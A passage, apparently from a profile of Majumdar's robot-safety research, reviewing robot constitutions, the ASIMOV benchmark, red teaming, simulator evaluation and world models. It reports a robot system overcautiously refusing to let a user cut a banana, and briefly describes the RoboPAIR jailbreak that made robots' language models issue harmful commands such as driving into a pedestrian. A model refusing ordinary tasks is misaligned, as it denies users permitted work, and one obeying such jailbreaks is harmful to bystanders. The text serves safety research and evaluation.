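Majumdar's clearest link to alignment research is *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025), which he wrote with four colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper addresses harm that depends on the meaning of a situation. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, and nobody can list all such rules in advance. The researchers adapted constitutional AI, an alignment method that guides a model with written principles. Their constitutions are lists of rules in ordinary language that a developer places at the start of the model's prompt.

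They generated many of the rules from photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, took an ordinary scene from a robot's camera and proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. An image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several possible contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad outcomes. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Other software combined the rules, leaving out duplicates and conflicts. To refine a rule, a model searched for a situation where the rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process.

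The same process produced questions for a benchmark, ASIMOV, which also draws on 2023 injury reports from American hospitals. Most questions ask whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. People labeled only 1,140 of the almost three million instructions in the full collection. A separate group of dilemmas includes a well-known thought experiment about catastrophic risk, in which a superintelligent AI is ordered to make as many paper clips as possible. Including it does not show how likely the researchers think such a catastrophe is.

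The researchers measured how often Gemini's judgments matched the human labels. They also ran an "adversary" mode, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
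| Two-line "good person" text, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The abstract's main result is the highest average, 84.3 percent, but most of the improvement over having no constitution comes from the adversary mode. In normal mode, the longest constitution in the table raised agreement by only about 4 points, and a two-line text did slightly better. Even that gain is uncertain, because the model answered a different question when it had no constitution, and Sermanet and colleagues noted that this put it at a disadvantage. The adversary mode does show that detailed rules depend less on the model's own values, but its prompt tells the model to keep obeying its constitution, which a real attacker is unlikely to do.

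These figures also come without the kind of guarantee that Majumdar's lab had worked on. At 87.7 percent, the model's answers differ from people's on about one question in eight, and the paper warns that its constitutions are not for uses that require safety guarantees. In a live demonstration, the system correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand, but it also refused to let a user cut a banana, on the grounds that the banana was fragile.

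The team then tested whether a second model could protect a robot after an attack on its main model had succeeded. The seven test cases were driving scenarios from RoboPAIR, a 2024 attack that Alexander Robey and colleagues used to make robots' language models produce harmful commands, such as driving into a pedestrian. Without a constitution or any special prompting, the checking model gave the right verdict in five of the seven cases. It was right in all seven with some of the constitutions, but also without a constitution when it was prompted to reason step by step and warned about manipulation. Seven cases are too few to show that the defence is reliable, or that the constitution is the important part.

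Sermanet and colleagues left out RoboPAIR's text-only scenarios because no constitution could help with them. If someone asks a robot to deliver a cake and the package contains a bomb, a robot that relies on the text alone has no way to know. Robey and co-authors argued in 2026 that alignment alone does not make robots safe. The cake example illustrates one reason why that might be true, since a model with good values can still cause harm if it has false information. Sermanet and colleagues likewise wrote that constitutions have to be part of a secure system with trustworthy sensors. They sketched a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, but they built only the checking model.

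## From 2025: finding failures before a robot is deployed

A robot that asks for help must detect its own uncertainty during the task. Since 2025, much of Majumdar's work has dealt with finding failures earlier, before anyone relies on the robot. Engineers use the term "red teaming" for a deliberate search for conditions in which a system fails.

The change suits robots that run on a single policy mapping camera images directly to motion, as many now do. One such policy at Google DeepMind outputs one second of movement at a time, as 50 commands. KnowNo's planner chose among five lettered options, which its designers could calibrate and show to a user. The DeepMind policy produces no such list, and many slightly different movements would do equally well.

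The causes of failure are also hard to guess. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded about 65 percent of the time. A person standing close to the table made little difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10 percent.

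### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar wrote *Predictive Red Teaming* with five Google DeepMind colleagues while on sabbatical there. They wanted to find such weaknesses without setting up each condition around a real robot. Their method has two stages.

In the first, an image-editing model alters photographs that the robot's cameras took at the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person near the table. It makes four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all. The researchers produced 100 edited images for each condition.

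In the second stage, an anomaly detector measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy under test. It feeds the image into the policy and records the policy's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers φ. The distance between two images is 1 − cos(φ₁, φ₂), which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. An image's anomaly score is its average distance from the five or ten most similar training images.

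The researchers used conformal prediction to set the cut-off so that the detector flags ordinary images about as often as the policy fails under ordinary conditions. If the policy succeeds 65 percent of the time, the detector flags about 35 percent of ordinary images. If it then flags 80 of the 100 images with a different table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 20 percent.

This prediction has no statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction limits how often the detector flags ordinary images, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar images lead to failed grasps. The team tested that hypothesis in more than 500 trials on a real arm. They ran two policies in twelve conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four objects that partly hid others, a person near the table and a changed table height.

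The predicted and observed success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for a policy that combined learned movements with conventional motion planning, and by 19 points for one that used learned movements alone. The method also ranked the conditions by difficulty fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7.

Majumdar and colleagues described errors of this size as roughly within the noise of a success rate estimated from about 20 trials. That is fair for the first policy, since even a perfect prediction would differ from a 20-trial estimate by up to 9 points on average through chance alone. The second policy's 19-point error is about twice that, so some of its predictions must have been substantially wrong.

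With errors of 10 to 19 points, a team can still tell a condition that ruins a policy from one that barely affects it. The errors are far too large to distinguish a 95 percent success rate from 99 percent. The method can therefore help a team decide where to test and what data to collect, but it can't show whether a robot is safe enough to deploy.

The researchers used the predictions to decide what data to collect. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions (blue light, a blue table and the changed height) and trained the first policy further on a mixture of old and new data. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lights and table colours for which they had collected no data. They compared the retrained policy only with the original, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain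 came from choosing the worst conditions and how much from having more varied data.

The method also misses anything a camera can't see, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Its edits are imperfect too. Changing the colour of the light doesn't change the shadows, and because the software edits each camera's image separately, a new object may not have the same shape in both views.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

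A simulator can run a policy thousands of times, but its results may be biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, with Majumdar as senior author, used a small number of real trials to correct the bias. They run n trials on the real robot, recreate each one in the simulator, and run N further trials in simulation only. If Yᵢ is the real score of trial i and fᵢ its simulated score, the estimated performance is

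(1/(n+N)) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where the first sum covers all the simulated trials and the second only the pairs. If the simulator gives an average of 80 percent, but the real robot does 10 points worse than its simulated copy across the pairs, the estimate is 70 percent.

The method, called SureSim, puts a confidence interval around this figure. The interval is valid for any finite number of trials and however bad the simulator is, as long as the test environments are independent draws from the distribution of interest. A poor simulator only makes the interval wider, much as a poor prior loosened the lab's PAC-Bayes bounds.

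The simulator helps only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores do. When the real and simulated scores have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² only if ρ exceeds 0.5.

In the experiments, simulation reduced the need for real trials more when its results correlated more closely with the real ones. The team tested a real arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials at a time. They measured how well one policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. The correlation was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points, which reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. When the team limited that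 policy's test to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

The savings are modest, and a 16-point interval is still wide. The independence assumption held only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from online collections of 3D models and not from the same source as the 120 real ones. Badithela and colleagues noted that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

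### Comparing two policies

Developers often just want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look favourable produces too many false discoveries. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows early stopping. Majumdar took part in the work, a collaboration between Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and the Toyota Research Institute.

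The test tracks a number X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the software multiplies X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier results. The team declares the new policy better if X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of a wrong declaration to 5 percent, however long the test runs. With ξ = 0.5, if the new policy always scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4, each pair multiplies X by 1.2, and the test ends after 17 pairs.

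STEP, the leading earlier test of this kind, accepts only success or failure for each trial. The new test also accepts partial credit, as a few older tests do, so it can distinguish a robot that completes 90 percent of a task from one that never moves. Snyder and colleagues applied it to data from an earlier study that covered five tasks in simulation and five on real robots. The table gives the total number of trials needed.

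| Setting | Fixed number of trials | Early stopping, success or failure | Early stopping, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The main reported saving, 70 percent, comes from simulation, while on real robots, where trials cost the most, the saving was 43 percent. One of the older partial-credit tests did about as well, needing 604 trials in simulation and 260 on real robots, so these savings come from early stopping and partial credit in general. The new test had a clearer advantage in a comparison of four other policies, where it needed 1,419 trials and the older test needed 1,881. Partial credit also changes what the test measures. In two of the real tasks, cutting an apple and clearing litter, the new policy made more progress on average, but 50 trials per policy did not show that it finished the task more often. A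 higher average score also does not mean that a policy's failures are less dangerous.

### Testing robots in generated video

Conventional simulators need a 3D model of every object, and they handle liquids and soft materials badly. One alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. In Majumdar's recent work, the world model is usually a video generator that takes a robot's planned movements as input.

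In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from Google's Veo 2. Majumdar is one of the 22 members of this Google DeepMind team, who are listed alphabetically. They trained Veo further on robot data so that, given an image of a scene and a sequence of robot positions, it could generate what four cameras would see next. The policy uses the generated images to produce new movements, the model generates the next images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

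The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction in familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

They then used image editing to add a new background, small or large soft toys as distractions, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most and distractions the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although this is based on only a few conditions. The videos also suggested why unfamiliar objects caused failures. When told to pick one up, the policy often reached for a familiar object instead.

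Simulating the whole run goes further than *Predictive Red Teaming*, which looked only at the first images of a run and which Choromanski and colleagues described as a heuristic. It matters most for hazards that depend on how the robot moves. In one generated scene, a user asked the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The team used props to reproduce both failures on a real robot.

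Those reproductions show that the simulator can find real semantic hazards. The team did not report how many of the simulator's alarms were false or how many real hazards it missed. The simulator had trouble with small objects and contact, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Other groups have since worked on longer simulations. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a video generator designed for long manipulation tasks, with a memory that persists as the video continues.

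### Measuring a world model's uncertainty

A video generator can invent objects, so a robot team needs to know which parts of a video to trust. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C³, a method that adds a small network to estimate this. The network uses the video model's internal features to estimate, for each small part of each frame, the probability q that the error is below a chosen threshold.

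One of the training penalties they used is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if that part is accurate and 0 if it is not. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q = p. Training therefore pushes q towards p. The accompanying proof assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, so, unlike conformal prediction, it gives no bound for a network trained on a finite dataset.

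On a large, varied set of robot videos, the model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 7 points on average and 17 at worst. But good calibration doesn't guarantee useful warnings. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of days, but that forecast doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The correlation between confidence and error, ideally −1, measures how well C³ separates good parts of a video from bad ones. On a smaller dataset, it was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for a more flexible version.

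The researchers also recorded 50 real runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper coverings. Calibration dropped only slightly, and the maps of uncertainty highlighted invented objects and false colours. Mei and colleagues acknowledged that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution, so support for this encouraging result comes from the 50 runs rather than the theory. C³ also estimates whether the video is accurate, not whether the robot succeeds or hurts someone. A video can be accurate almost everywhere but still be wrong about whether the gripper touches a hand.

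### The lab's bet on world models

By 2026 these projects had become a research programme. On its research page, Majumdar's IRoM Lab bets that "the technical path to truly helpful robots runs through world models", because video generators produce realistic images, can simulate difficult physical contact and improve with more data. The page lists nine open questions, three of them directly about safety.

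One question is how to measure a world model's uncertainty rigorously, so that a planner knows "when to trust the dream and when to fall back on reality". Another is how to combine a little real data with a world model to find and fix a policy's weaknesses. The third is how to train a world model that also scores progress and safety, which the lab concedes is hard because "safety judgments need the very failures we hope never happen". None of the nine questions is about when a robot should ask a person for help, although the lab still wants robots that collaborate safely with people.

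The page also features a spring 2026 presentation at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, called *Trustworthy World Models for Safe Generalist Robots*. In the abstract for an April 2026 Caltech seminar, *Robots That Learn To Model The World By Playing*, Majumdar (2026) proposed using world models as "simulators" to evaluate the reliability and safety of policies, and to train them. According to the seminar notice, he spends 20 percent of his time in Google DeepMind's Robotics Safety & Alignment team.

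In April 2026, as a new co-director of Princeton Robotics, Majumdar told Princeton Engineering that the field needs to focus on long-term research directions and "that's where academia shines". His own projects partly divide the work between academia and industry. Princeton researchers led the project on correcting simulators, which used one robot arm and existing simulation software. The Veo study depended on Google's own video model and on policies trained with a year of data from a fleet of robots. According to the lab's page, industry partners let it work at a scale that universities can rarely manage alone.

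### Rare failures in a generated world

One objection to the bet is that a world model learns from recorded events, so it may be least accurate about the rare events that matter most for safety. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, that a generated video can show success where the real robot would fail, which makes the policy look better than it is. More generally, they found that checks that take fewer resources tend to be less credible.

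Majumdar's lab has produced some of the best evidence for the objection. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) noted in *PlayWorld* that most robot world models learn from human demonstrations, which usually show successful runs. When such a model makes a small error as the gripper touches an object, the rest of the video often drifts towards success. The Veo simulator erred towards pessimism, so a team can't assume the bias is always optimistic and subtract a fixed amount.

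The lab addresses this by letting robots play. A vision-language model looks at the scene and proposes tasks, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a general-purpose policy attempts them. Oddly worded tasks make the policy's behavior less predictable and more varied. Limits on the robot's joints and workspace let it run unsupervised for up to eight hours. The table shows how much generated video differs from real video on a standard perceptual measure, where lower is better.

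| Event in the video | 6 hours of human demonstrations | 6 hours of robot play | 30 hours of robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deforms | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With the same six hours of data, play data reduced the error by 18 percent for missed grasps but only 2 percent for successes. This supports the idea that a lack of failures in the data was part of the problem. Yin and colleagues also reported that play data improved failure prediction and policy evaluation by up to 40 percent, and that training a policy inside the resulting world model raised the policy's real-world success rate by up to 65 percent.

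Play resolves the objection only for failures that do little harm. A robot can drop a toy all night, but it can't practise crushing a hand or spilling hot oil. The limits that make unsupervised play safe also keep some dangerous movements out of the data.

Statistical correction doesn't fill that gap. If a policy causes an injury once in 10,000 runs, 60 paired trials have about a 0.6 percent chance of including one, so they would almost certainly provide no evidence about whether the simulator reproduces the injury correctly. More simulated runs can't make up for this if the simulator never generates the injury.

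World models are therefore better suited to finding dangerous failures than to showing that none remain. If a world model predicts that a robot will close a laptop on a pair of scissors, engineers can test the prediction with props and discard it if it is wrong. Confirming the low failure rate implied by 10,000 predicted safe runs would take either tens of thousands of real runs or independent evidence that the model is accurate about accidents that were not in its training data.
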